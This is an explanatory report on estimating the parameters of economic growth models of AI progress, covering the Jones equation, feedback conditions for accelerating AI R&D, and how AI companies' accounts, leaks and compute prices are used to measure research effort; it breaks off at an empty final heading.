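# Estimating the Parameters of Economic Growth Models of AI Progress

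## The growth model and the parameters it needs

Growth models of AI progress are small systems of equations that economists and AI researchers use to study whether progress speeds up, holds steady or slows down as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. The equations come from the economics of innovation, where they describe how research effort turns into better crops, drugs and computer chips. The AI versions connect the efficiency of the algorithms, the capability of the resulting systems and the amount of research done. The answer depends on a few numbers, called parameters, that nobody observes directly.

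AI already feeds back into AI research to some extent. According to figures from the AI company Anthropic, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI systems wrote only a few per cent of the code the company approved in January 2025, but more than 80% by May 2026. People often call this feedback "recursive self-improvement". METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI systems, points out that some writers use the phrase for any feedback, and others only for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration", which means AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. AI can be useful to AI researchers without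 meeting this much stricter condition.

The core equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that an economy with more research would grow faster, but Jones (1995) argued that the record of industrialised economies contradicted them. In his alternative, research still drives growth, but the long-run rate depends on outside factors such as population growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, added AI to this kind of model and warned that growth may depend less on what people do well than on what is essential and hard to improve. Cunningham and colleagues credit Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy with an early formal model of how an AI take-off might unfold. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recalls older, little-read work by Ray Solomonoff, who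 wrote down differential equations for AI feedback in 1985.

### The Jones equation

Training compute (T) is the computing power used in a final training run. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If last year's methods needed 100 units of training compute to reach some test score and this year's need 25, A has risen fourfold.

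Research effort (R) is an index of everything that goes into finding better algorithms: human researchers (L), experimental compute (E), and the inference compute (K) that runs AI systems doing research. The Jones equation ties the two together. In the form that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use, it reads:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant θ only sets the units. The two exponents carry the economics.

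λ, the parallel exponent, measures how strongly discovery speeds up when more effort goes in at once. At λ = 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate of A. At λ = 0.5 it raises the growth rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

β, the difficulty exponent, measures how fast further proportional gains get harder. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 29% for the same effort. The usual name is "fishing out". Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of fish that AI researchers have already caught: removing duplicated text from web-scraped training data, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. Nobody gets to make either discovery twice.

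If research effort stays constant, A keeps rising, but its growth rate falls because each gain makes the next proportional gain slower. With β = 0.5, A eventually grows roughly as the square of time, which is much slower than exponential growth. For A to grow at a constant proportional rate, research effort has to keep growing.

How fast? For the growth rate to stay constant, the push from R^λ must exactly cancel the drag from A^(−β). That means λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A, or:

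growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R = λ/β

A period in which every quantity grows at a constant rate is a balanced growth path, and the ratio λ/β is the return to research. If it is 1.5, each 1% of growth in effort goes, in the long run, with 1.5% of growth in efficiency. (Published central estimates lie between about 0.8 and 4, by Tadepalli's count.)

The ratio omits some of the information in the separate exponents. A world with λ and β both at 0.5 has the same return to research and the same long-run growth as a world with both at 1. But doubling research effort overnight would speed up progress by 41% in the first world and by 100% in the second. In the second world, the boost would then wear off after a smaller gain in A.

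### Closing the loop

So far research effort has come from outside the model. Two more links let AI feed it.

The first link runs from algorithms to capability (C), a single index of what a model can do. The usual assumption is that capability depends on effective compute, A × T, so that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as a tenfold larger training run. Cunningham and colleagues adopt this assumption but note evidence that some algorithmic gains help more at large scale, in which case better algorithms and bigger training runs are not interchangeable.

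The second link runs from capability back to research effort. A more capable AI system gets more research out of the same chips.

Economists measure the strength of such links with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs fixed. Working out the condition for self-sustaining acceleration from elasticities takes four steps. The first is to raise A by 1% while holding human researchers and all compute fixed.

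1. Capability rises by the elasticity of C to A, in per cent.
2. Research effort rises by that amount times the elasticity of R to C.
3. The extra effort raises the growth rate of A by λ times the result.
4. Meanwhile the remaining problems are harder, which lowers the growth rate by β per cent.

Progress accelerates if step 3 outweighs step 4. Dividing both by β gives:

(λ/β) × (elasticity of R to C) × (elasticity of C to A) > 1

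The left-hand side is the feedback strength. In two invented cases, λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 and the elasticity of C to A is 2, but a 1% rise in capability adds 0.3% to research effort in the first case and 0.6% in the second.

| | Elasticity of R to C = 0.3 | Elasticity of R to C = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback strength | 1.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.72 | 1.2 × 0.6 × 2 = 1.44 |
| When A doubles, capability rises | 4-fold | 4-fold |
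| Research effort rises | 1.52-fold | 2.30-fold |
| Extra effort multiplies the growth rate by | 1.28 | 1.65 |
| Harder problems multiply it by | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Net effect on the growth rate | 0.91 | 1.16 |
| If the first doubling of A takes a year, the tenth takes | 2.4 years | 3 months |

In the left-hand column, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 9%, compared with 29% without AI's help. Researchers at such a company could truthfully report that each new model sped up their work more than the last, even as the growth rate fell toward zero.

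In the right-hand column, the doublings come ever faster, so infinitely many fit into about seven years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since the model must stop fitting before then. He also shows that the infinity depends on the choice of equation. If the rate of change of A were proportional to A × log(A) instead of to a power of A, growth would outpace every exponential but never reach infinity at a finite date. Acceleration is therefore a safer claim than a singularity, although in the Jones equation with constant exponents, acceleration always leads to a singularity.

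The elasticities may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on the chips. If it is at 50% efficiency now, it can only improve by another factor of two. A company might rise above the threshold of 1 because of such gains, speed up for a while, and fall back below it when the gains run out.

Much of the literature uses a shorter test, λ/β > 1, which omits the other two terms and applies after full automation. If AI does all the research, and the amount of AI labour is compute times efficiency, then 1% more efficiency means 1% more research effort, so the two elasticities multiply to 1 and drop out. According to Chan and colleagues, progress then fades if λ/β, the return to research, is below 1, continues at the same rate if it is exactly 1, and accelerates for as long as it stays above 1. A return of 1.2 would therefore mean accelerating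 progress in a fully automated laboratory, but on its own it isn't much use for predicting whether progress would accelerate in a laboratory that still depends on people.

Tadepalli makes a more basic objection, to treating research effort as a single quantity. If workers simply supply different amounts of the same thing, then some number of first-year computer-science students can do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and it is hard to disagree. He instead divides research into many tasks, all of them necessary. AI can perform some share of these tasks, with some efficiency per chip. An explosion then requires both the share and the efficiency to improve fast enough, because extra progress on one cannot make up for too little on the other.

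Tadepalli's model is compatible with the product condition. Both depend on how much research effort rises when A rises by 1%. The product condition uses today's value of that number, while Tadepalli's model shows that its eventual value is set by the slower of the two margins. Feedback strength can therefore be above 1 this year and below 1 later, once the tasks that AI cannot do dominate.

### One equation, several notations

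Some papers write this equation in terms of the growth rate of A, as above, and others in terms of the absolute change, Ȧ, which is the growth rate times A. In the second form, the exponent on A is 1 − β. Many growth economists write this exponent as φ, and Cunningham and colleagues write it as an elasticity, ε(Ȧ,A), which they allow to vary.

| Quantity | Erdil and colleagues | With φ | Cunningham and colleagues | Ord |
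|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel exponent | λ | λ | ε(Ȧ,R) | λ |
| Exponent on A in the equation for Ȧ | 1 − β | φ | ε(Ȧ,A) | 1 − β |
| Difficulty exponent | β | 1 − φ | 1 − ε(Ȧ,A) | β |
| Return to research | r = λ/β | λ/(1 − φ) | ε(Ȧ,R) ÷ (1 − ε(Ȧ,A)) | λ/β, with no symbol |
| Meaning of the letter r | λ/β | varies | not in use | 1 + λ − β |

The last row is easy to misread because r has two definitions. Ord's r exceeds 1 exactly when the other r, λ/β, does, so either one shows whether a fully automated system accelerates, but their values differ. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, λ/β is 2 and Ord's r is 1.3. The letter C also changes meaning, from capability in Cunningham and colleagues' notation to compute in Ord's.

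### What data can and cannot pin down

Spending, wages, chip prices, headcounts, revenue and benchmark scores are observables, meaning that someone can record them without a theory, even if AI companies publish only some of them. The exponents and elasticities are parameters, which must be estimated because they can't be recorded directly.

A and R fall in between, because they can be charted like data but have to be constructed. An analyst infers A by comparing how much compute different generations of models needed to reach the same score, and builds R by adding up unlike things such as salaries and chips. Erdil and colleagues show how much room this leaves for judgment. A study of progress in computer chess could count only the people working on leading chess engines, or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count can grow far faster because it starts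 from a lower base, and faster growth in R lowers the estimated return to research for the same record of progress.

Even perfect series for A and R would leave the problem that economists call identification. A parameter is identified if, given the model, unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The textbook example is a demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price. Suppose a café sold 100 cups of coffee a day at $3 ten years ago and sells 150 a day at $4 now. Demand may have risen for another reason, such as an office block opening next door, so these figures don't show that higher prices attract customers. Each pair of price and quantity shows only where supply and demand met that year. Many different demand curves are consistent with the same points, and more records of the same kind would not determine which is right.

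A frost in Brazil raises the cost of a café's beans without changing its customers' tastes. If the café then raises its price by 10% and sales fall by 5%, the owner has learned something about how demand responds to price. Estimation means working out the size of that response from a limited set of frosts, with a margin of error. If there has been no frost, the owner can calibrate instead, by taking the figure from a study of cafés in another city and judging that her customers are similar enough.

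If research effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow at steady rates, λ = β = 0.5 fits the record exactly as well as λ = β = 1, and so does every other pair with the same ratio. A longer record of steady growth cannot separate them. A sudden change in research effort could, if something other than research progress caused it, but laboratories tend to hire and buy chips when research is going well, so effort follows progress as well as causing it. Estimating the ratio also depends on the assumption of balanced growth. If effort has surged recently and efficiency has not had time to respond, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of effort gives the wrong value for λ/β.

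Tadepalli notes that the level of technology in his model has no natural units, so data can only identify combinations of parameters. Suppose one analyst measures A by compute saved and another uses the square of that number. The second analyst's β is half as large and her return to research twice as large, but her elasticity of C to A is also half as large, so the feedback strength is the same. The scale chosen for capability cancels in the same way, which helps because nobody knows the right one. The cancellation fails if someone combines a return to research from one paper with an elasticity from a paper that defines A differently.

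Most of the work on AI is calibration. Cunningham and colleagues take growth rates from several studies. They find almost no evidence on the elasticity of R to C, so they solve for the value it would need to reach, which is 0.15 on their scale for capability. METR, where two of the paper's authors are researchers, describes the exercise as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". Tadepalli needs to know how readily one research task substitutes for another, and uses a value of 0.61 from GATE, a model of AI automation by the research group Epoch AI. Models of that kind draw on economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Applying those estimates to AI research assumes that chips replace researchers about as easily as machines replace workers in general. That assumption is a guess, so he lets the value range from 0 to 0.83.

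## What AI companies disclose about spending, staff and compute

To build an index of research effort for one company, an analyst needs yearly quantities and prices for its researchers, experimental compute and inference compute. No frontier AI company publishes all of this. Outsiders gather what they can from company accounts, share prospectuses and leaks, and guess the rest. Most of these sources combine experiments and final training runs in a single total, usually called research (or R&D) compute.

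### Accounts and prospectuses

The oldest records are legally required accounts. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, files annual accounts in the UK, where large companies must report staff costs and average headcount. But those accounts cover one legal entity, and the research organisation has extended well beyond it since Google merged DeepMind with its Brain team in 2023. Google also supplies the chips, so any compute cost in DeepMind's accounts depends on what Google decides to charge.

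OpenAI began as a non-profit, and American non-profits file a public tax return that lists salaries and other broad types of expense. These returns are useful for studying OpenAI's first few years, but in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, and most of the spending moved there and was no longer public.

A prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public, is more useful. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published theirs around their Hong Kong listings in January 2026. Epoch AI used both to split the companies' expenses by type, and added a rougher split for Anthropic from figures reported by the news site The Information.

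| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Compute for serving customers | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff | $2.9 billion, including "other" | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | not separable | $86 million | $48 million |
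| Ceiling on researchers' share of pay plus research compute | 41% | 25% | 28% |

The last row is calculated from the others. It counts every employee as a researcher and, for Anthropic, all unexplained spending as pay, so researchers' true share of costs should be lower, though the accounts aren't detailed enough to determine by how much.

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus, known as an S-1, to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the full document on 26 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. (The headline net loss of $80.7 billion is no guide to spending, because $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as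 Anthropic's own valuation rose.)

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates the research part of that bill. From the $8.95 billion, it subtracts the $2.38 billion that Anthropic booked as the cost of serving customers and at most $640 million for free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. This leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total. The same calculation for the first half of 2025 gives $1.2 billion, so spending on research compute rose about fivefold in a year.

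That remainder still combines final training runs, experiments, and Anthropic's own use of Claude, which the growth model treats as separate inputs. The subtraction is also uncertain, because Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, according to Tom's Hardware, doesn't disclose how it divides the cost.

The prospectus allows a check on the earlier leak. The Information's figures implied revenue of $4.5 billion for 2025, and the actual number was $4.6 billion. The leaked research spending is also consistent with the prospectus. If Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, including $1.2 billion in the first half, it spent $2.9 billion in the second half, which falls between $1.2 billion and $5.9 billion. Neither comparison is a strong test of the split between research and serving customers, but the leaked totals were not wildly wrong.

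### Leaks and the datasets built on them

OpenAI has pushed its own listing to 2027, so leaks remain the main source on its spending. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, reports that the writer Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 and that the *Financial Times* verified it. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier. The audited total is useful, but it doesn't show how much of the Microsoft spending was for experiments, final training runs or serving ChatGPT users.

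Companies also sometimes disclose figures voluntarily. Cunningham and colleagues quote an OpenAI launch post from July 2026, which reported that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't report the share itself, which the model also needs. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, but it could have ended anywhere from near zero to nearly 100%.

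Suppliers' filings can contain details that a company's own documents leave out. Augment's market commentary *Anthropic's S-1*, published before Anthropic's prospectus came out, listed a reported contract under which Anthropic would pay xAI $1.25 billion a month for compute. The contract had surfaced in a SpaceX filing.

Many researchers get such figures from Epoch AI's dataset on AI companies, which covers revenue, funding, staff and compute. The dataset saves a great deal of work, but it isn't independent of the leaks. When Epoch AI used it for OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, the numbers came originally from reports in The Information and *The New York Times*. Agreement between the dataset and the newspapers may therefore not confirm a figure, because both can rest on the same report. There is less data on quantities of chips. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's number of chips from the total power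 capacity the company disclosed for its data centres, but the author says they have no great estimate of the compute that each of the five largest frontier developers uses.

### How much research compute goes into final training runs

Training compute is easier to estimate than experimental compute because people can see the finished model. The usual approach is therefore to estimate the compute used to train the released models, subtract it from total research compute, and count the remainder as experimental compute.

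In October 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI used leaked documents to estimate OpenAI's spending on training and research compute in 2024. The documents showed $3 billion for training compute, plus $1 billion for "research compute" that OpenAI was spreading over several years. He assumed the period was two years, which made the full research cost $2 billion and the total $5 billion. He then listed the models that OpenAI released or announced from spring 2024 to spring 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release.

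GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the cost of the models on that list. Its training took an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The estimate drew partly on satellite imagery of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The geometric means of each range's endpoints are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per chip-hour, which gives a cost of roughly $390 million. The other models brought the total to around $500 million, a tenth of the research compute bill.

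The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections, and the two-year assumption is a guess. Neither affects the conclusion much. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the final runs' share would drop to about 8%, and if the $1 billion was one year's spending, it would rise to about 12%.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for the two Chinese companies. They took research compute spending from the prospectuses and estimated the cost of each released model from the number of operations its training required. They divided that number by the operations a chip performs in an hour to get chip-hours, then multiplied by an hourly rental price. A run of 10^24 operations on the chips they assume, at 25% of peak speed, takes 1.1 million chip-hours and costs $2.2 million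 at $2 an hour. But they allow for pre-training speeds from 15% to 35% of peak and prices from $1.50 to $3 an hour, so the same run could cost between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

Their central estimates for the final runs' share are 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost they estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models it falls to about 12%, but this understates the share because they couldn't also remove Hailuo's experiments from the total. Z.ai's figure is probably too high, because the total leaves out research use of hardware that Z.ai owns, which its prospectus doesn't report separately.

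Denain and Wu use $141 million for MiniMax's spending in the four quarters to September 2025, while Epoch AI's spending table has $142 million for the last three of those quarters. The figures can't both be right if both use the same definition of spending, unless MiniMax spent nothing in the last quarter of 2024.

Cunningham and colleagues report that Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) found similar ratios for OLMo 3, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Because the pattern appears at four developers of very different sizes, it is unlikely to be an artifact of OpenAI's accounting.

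The makeup of the other 80% or 90% is less clear. Denain and Wu list experiments at various scales, synthetic data generation, basic research and models that were never released. Counting all of it as experimental compute (E) includes some inference and some failed full training runs. These percentages are also shares of spending rather than of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while engineers fix bugs or restart failed jobs. If final runs use chips twice as efficiently as experiments, 10% of the spending pays for 18% of the operations.

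### From accounts to research inputs

Accountants sort spending in ways that suit investors and tax authorities, and the categories of a growth model cut across theirs.

Headcounts, for example, can overstate growth in research staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year over 2023–2025. They also cite Whitfill and Wu (2025), who found a similar rate at Anthropic and OpenAI over 2022–2024. These figures mostly count all employees, including non-research staff such as salespeople. If a company grows from 1,000 staff to 3,000 while the share of researchers falls from 50% to 30%, its research staff grows from 500 to 900, a factor of 1.8 rather than 3. An analyst who used the larger number would understate the return to research. Some jobs also can't be classified as either research or non-research, such as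 that of an engineer who improves a coding tool for both customers and colleagues.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. People still use this figure when they need a cost share for human researchers, but it predates the widespread use of coding agents in laboratories. The ceilings of 25% and 28% for the Chinese companies suggest a lower share, but pay levels differ between countries, and the percentages are shares of different totals, the cost of training a model and a company's research budget.

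Employees at these companies receive a large part of their pay as shares. Epoch AI includes this in its spending table, and leaving it out would greatly understate the cost of researchers. Even with shares included, the recorded expense may not match what researchers cost now, because US accounting rules generally value shares on the day they are granted. If a researcher received $1 million of shares that are now worth $10 million, the accounts still show $1 million, but a rival trying to hire her has to consider the $10 million.

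Compute prices are unclear when suppliers are also investors. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power. In such deals, an investor can pay partly in cloud credits, which may be priced differently from the market rate. If $1 billion of credits buys compute that other customers could rent for $700 million, dividing the $1 billion by the market price overstates the quantity of compute by 43%.

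Whether a company rents or owns its chips also changes its spending figures, even if it runs the same experiments. Renting a chip for a year at $2 an hour costs about $17,500. Buying one for, say, $40,000 and writing it off over five years adds $8,000 a year to expenses, plus power and buildings, although the company pays the whole $40,000 at the start. OpenAI rented nearly all its compute in 2024, which makes its figures for that year unusually easy to interpret. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, so its future spending will include both rental and ownership costs.

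Unlike the earlier figures, the $567 billion in that headline describes future purchases of compute, none of which has been used for training yet. The total also depends on what is counted. Tom's Hardware and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both arrive at roughly $800 billion.

The hardest costs to separate are those of research and serving customers, because the same chips can do both at different times and someone has to decide how to divide their cost. OpenAI's $1.8 billion of inference spending in 2024 presumably excludes what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. When an Anthropic engineer asks Claude to debug a training script, the compute used is inference compute for research (K) in the growth model. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic records this under research and development, along with the cost of training the next model.

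### Training compute since 2024

Outsiders could once estimate training compute with a simple rule. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or fragment of a word). A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Outsiders can't apply the rule if the developer keeps both numbers secret. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing pre-training compute in 2024, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure for the systems it covers.

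Training changed at about the same time. Developers now train reasoning models with long periods of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies have not published most of what they know about how this stage scales, so Josh You's estimates span wide ranges. His range for the extra training of OpenAI's o-series reasoning models is 1% to 30% of the underlying model's compute, and his high estimate for the video model Sora Turbo is 100 times his low one.

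Spending figures can't replace missing data on training compute, because the two no longer rise together. Epoch AI argues that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's projected research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Errors in compute estimates also cause errors in estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If the compute estimate for a new model is three times too high, the model's algorithms will look three times less efficient than they are.

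### What companies withhold and what researchers ask for

Companies could fill most of these gaps with little effort. Chan and colleagues, who propose 14 metrics of how far AI has automated AI research, point out that companies already track their compute closely to control costs, keep headcounts in their personnel departments, and calculate research spending for tax purposes. They think a company could report compute's share of research spending with straightforward accounting.

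The stronger reasons for withholding these figures are commercial. A breakdown of compute use would show rivals how much compute a company has and how productively it uses it, which is why Chan and colleagues rate it as highly sensitive. Salary data could provoke public criticism or resentment among colleagues. Companies that trail their competitors have little desire to reveal it, and some may understate automation because they fear government intervention. Headcounts by team would also help recruiters identify teams to hire from.

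Growth models most lack data on inference compute used for research, which may also be the figure that companies guard most closely. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning that its AI builds better AI, and the company expects to lose to rivals if it fails to do this. The amount of compute it devotes to this work is close to a trade secret.

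Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish totals for the whole industry. An industry-wide figure for research effort would still suit growth models, because ideas spread between companies and analysts usually estimate algorithmic efficiency for the field as a whole. It would not help analysts compare companies or notice that one had started to move ahead of the others.

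The table combines the two lists of requests. All rows come from Cunningham and colleagues except compute's share of research spending and the use of researchers' time, which only Chan and colleagues propose. The sensitivity ratings are for the closest metric on Chan and colleagues' list, where there is one.

| Figure that researchers want | What it would inform | Sensitivity, per Chan and colleagues |
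|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model since 2024, including post-training | Growth of algorithmic efficiency (A); elasticity of capability to training compute | High |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | Whether better algorithms and more training compute raise capability equally | Low to moderate |
| Research staff by role and seniority | Growth and cost share of human researchers (L), and so the return to research (λ/β) | Moderate to high |
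| Experimental compute by research area and year | Growth and cost share of experimental compute (E); how far experiments limit automated research | High |
| Inference compute used for research, by year | Growth and cost share of K; elasticity of research effort to capability | High |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Growth of research effort (R) | Not rated |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Cost shares of compute and labour; a rough sign of automation | Moderate |
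| Progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both, from trials or surveys of managers | Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Not rated |
| Trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' output | Elasticity of research effort to capability | Low to moderate |
| Up-to-date tests of how far extra inference can replace extra training | Quality exponent (γ) | Not rated |
| How researchers divide their working time | Which research tasks AI has taken over; no single parameter | Low to moderate |

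## Measuring research effort from spending, input prices and quantities

Suppose a laboratory doubles its research staff and quadruples its research compute in a year. Its research effort (R) has grown by a factor of between two and four, depending on the weight of each input. Laboratories don't publish these weights, and their managers may not know them. Economists infer them from the laboratory's budget, assuming that it minimizes the cost of its research.

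### Why cost shares can stand in for elasticities

When a laboratory uses the cheapest mix of inputs for its research, the last dollar spent on each input adds the same amount of research. If the last dollar spent on chips added more than the last dollar spent on salaries, the laboratory could move a dollar from salaries to chips and get more research for the same money. Cunningham and colleagues combine this condition with constant returns to scale, which means that 1% more of every input produces 1% more research effort.

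Take a laboratory that spends $30 million a year on researchers, $60 million on experimental compute and $10 million on inference compute for research.

1. Raising every input by 1% costs $1 million and, under constant returns, raises research effort by 1%.
2. Every extra dollar adds the same amount of research, so an extra $1 million raises research effort by 1% whichever input it buys.
3. Hiring 1% more researchers costs $300,000, so it raises research effort by 0.3%.
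4. The elasticity of research effort to researchers is therefore 0.3, which is also their share of the budget.

In symbols, let input i have quantity X_i and price p_i, and let ∂R/∂X_i be the research effort that one more unit of it adds. At the cheapest mix, p_i = μ × ∂R/∂X_i, where μ is the cost of one more unit of research effort and is the same for every input. The cost share is then:

S_i = p_i X_i ÷ Σ p_j X_j = (∂R/∂X_i) X_i ÷ Σ (∂R/∂X_j) X_j

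The μ cancels, and under constant returns the last sum equals R (Euler's theorem). This leaves (∂R/∂X_i) × X_i ÷ R, the elasticity of R with respect to input i.

Constant returns is a reasonable assumption even though researchers duplicate each other's work, because R is an index without natural units and the parallel exponent λ already accounts for any loss from doing more research at once.

Cost minimisation is also a weaker assumption than it looks. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) separate a company's choice of how much research to do from its choice of the cheapest mix of staff and compute for that amount. The assumption applies only to the mix, so a company's cost shares can still be informative even if it spends far too much on research because it fears losing a race.

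### Adding up the inputs

Once the shares are known, growth in research effort is a weighted sum:

growth of R = S_L × growth of L + S_E × growth of E + S_K × growth of K

Growth here means the change in the natural logarithm, so a doubling counts as 0.69 and a tripling as 1.10. If the laboratory that doubled its staff and quadrupled its compute spends 30% of its budget on researchers and 70% on compute, its research effort grows by 0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 1.39 = 1.18, or about 3.2-fold.

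Published shares from other industries can mislead. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses official statistics for the American research and development services industry, where pay makes up about 80% of value added, and assigns the other 20% to computing. With those weights, the same laboratory's research effort would grow only 2.3-fold. That industry covers far more than AI, and in the accounts of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, researchers' share is 41% or less.

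When all inputs grow at the same rate, research effort grows at that rate too, whatever each input's share. Cunningham and colleagues assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so research effort also triples. Inference compute is the input most likely to make the shares matter, because its growth has been so different from that of the other inputs.

### Subtracting prices from spending

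An analyst who knows a laboratory's total spending but not its quantities can work from prices. Spending is price times quantity, so its growth is the share-weighted growth of input prices plus the share-weighted growth of input quantities. The quantity part is growth in research effort, which gives:

growth of R = growth of research spending − growth of an input price index

This is the weighted sum rearranged. If the two calculations disagree, some of the data must be wrong, but their agreement is not evidence that the laboratory minimises costs.

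A suitable price index is hard to find. Erdil and colleagues report that economists of innovation commonly divide research spending by researchers' wages. This makes sense when most of the money goes to people. But Whitfill and Wu, who built price series for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek covering parts of 2014–2024, found that compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Neither a wage index nor a chip price index captures both this change and the rise in pay. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing index is suitable, and ask laboratories to construct their own.

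The choice can determine whether the estimated return to research (λ/β) is above or below 1. The table below shows an invented year in which research spending triples, pay rises by 20%, the price of compute falls by 30%, and spending on researchers stays at 30% of the budget. The last column assumes balanced growth and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency.

| Price index | Change in index | Growth in research effort | Implied λ/β |
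|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | +3% | 2.9-fold | 1.03 |
| Researchers' pay | +20% | 2.5-fold | 1.20 |
| Price of compute | −30% | 4.3-fold | 0.75 |
| Pay and compute, weighted by cost share | −18% | 3.6-fold | 0.85 |

Building the weighted index takes a lot of guesswork. Where DeepMind and OpenAI had published accounts, Whitfill and Wu estimated pay by dividing staff costs by headcount. Elsewhere they looked up salaries for mid-level scientists in job postings and on salary websites, and assumed that salary was 40% of total pay. For compute, they guessed which chips each company was using and divided those chips' rental price by the number of operations a chip can perform per hour.

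An analyst also cannot assume that compute keeps getting cheaper. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in October 2026 that hourly rents since January had risen by 35% for Nvidia's H100 chip, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If the price of compute in the invented year had risen by 35% instead of falling by 30%, research effort would have grown 2.3-fold instead of 3.6-fold.

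Measures of rental prices disagree even for a single chip, the H100. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the $2.74 transaction price with a median advertised price of $3.53 in the same month. Averages across chips are even harder to interpret, because the prices of different chips can move in opposite directions. In Sarı (2026), *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, the median posted price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while that of the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. Newer chips also do more work per hour, so hourly prices don't measure the price per operation.

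The research firm SemiAnalysis publishes an hourly index of rental prices, described in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. But the index covers only compute, and many companies don't pay today's rental price. Customers who signed fixed-price contracts in the past two years now pay less than new customers, according to *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. If an analyst divides spending under old contracts by an index of current prices, the company will seem to have rented fewer chips than it did. That understates growth in research effort and overstates the return to research.

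### When the assumptions fail

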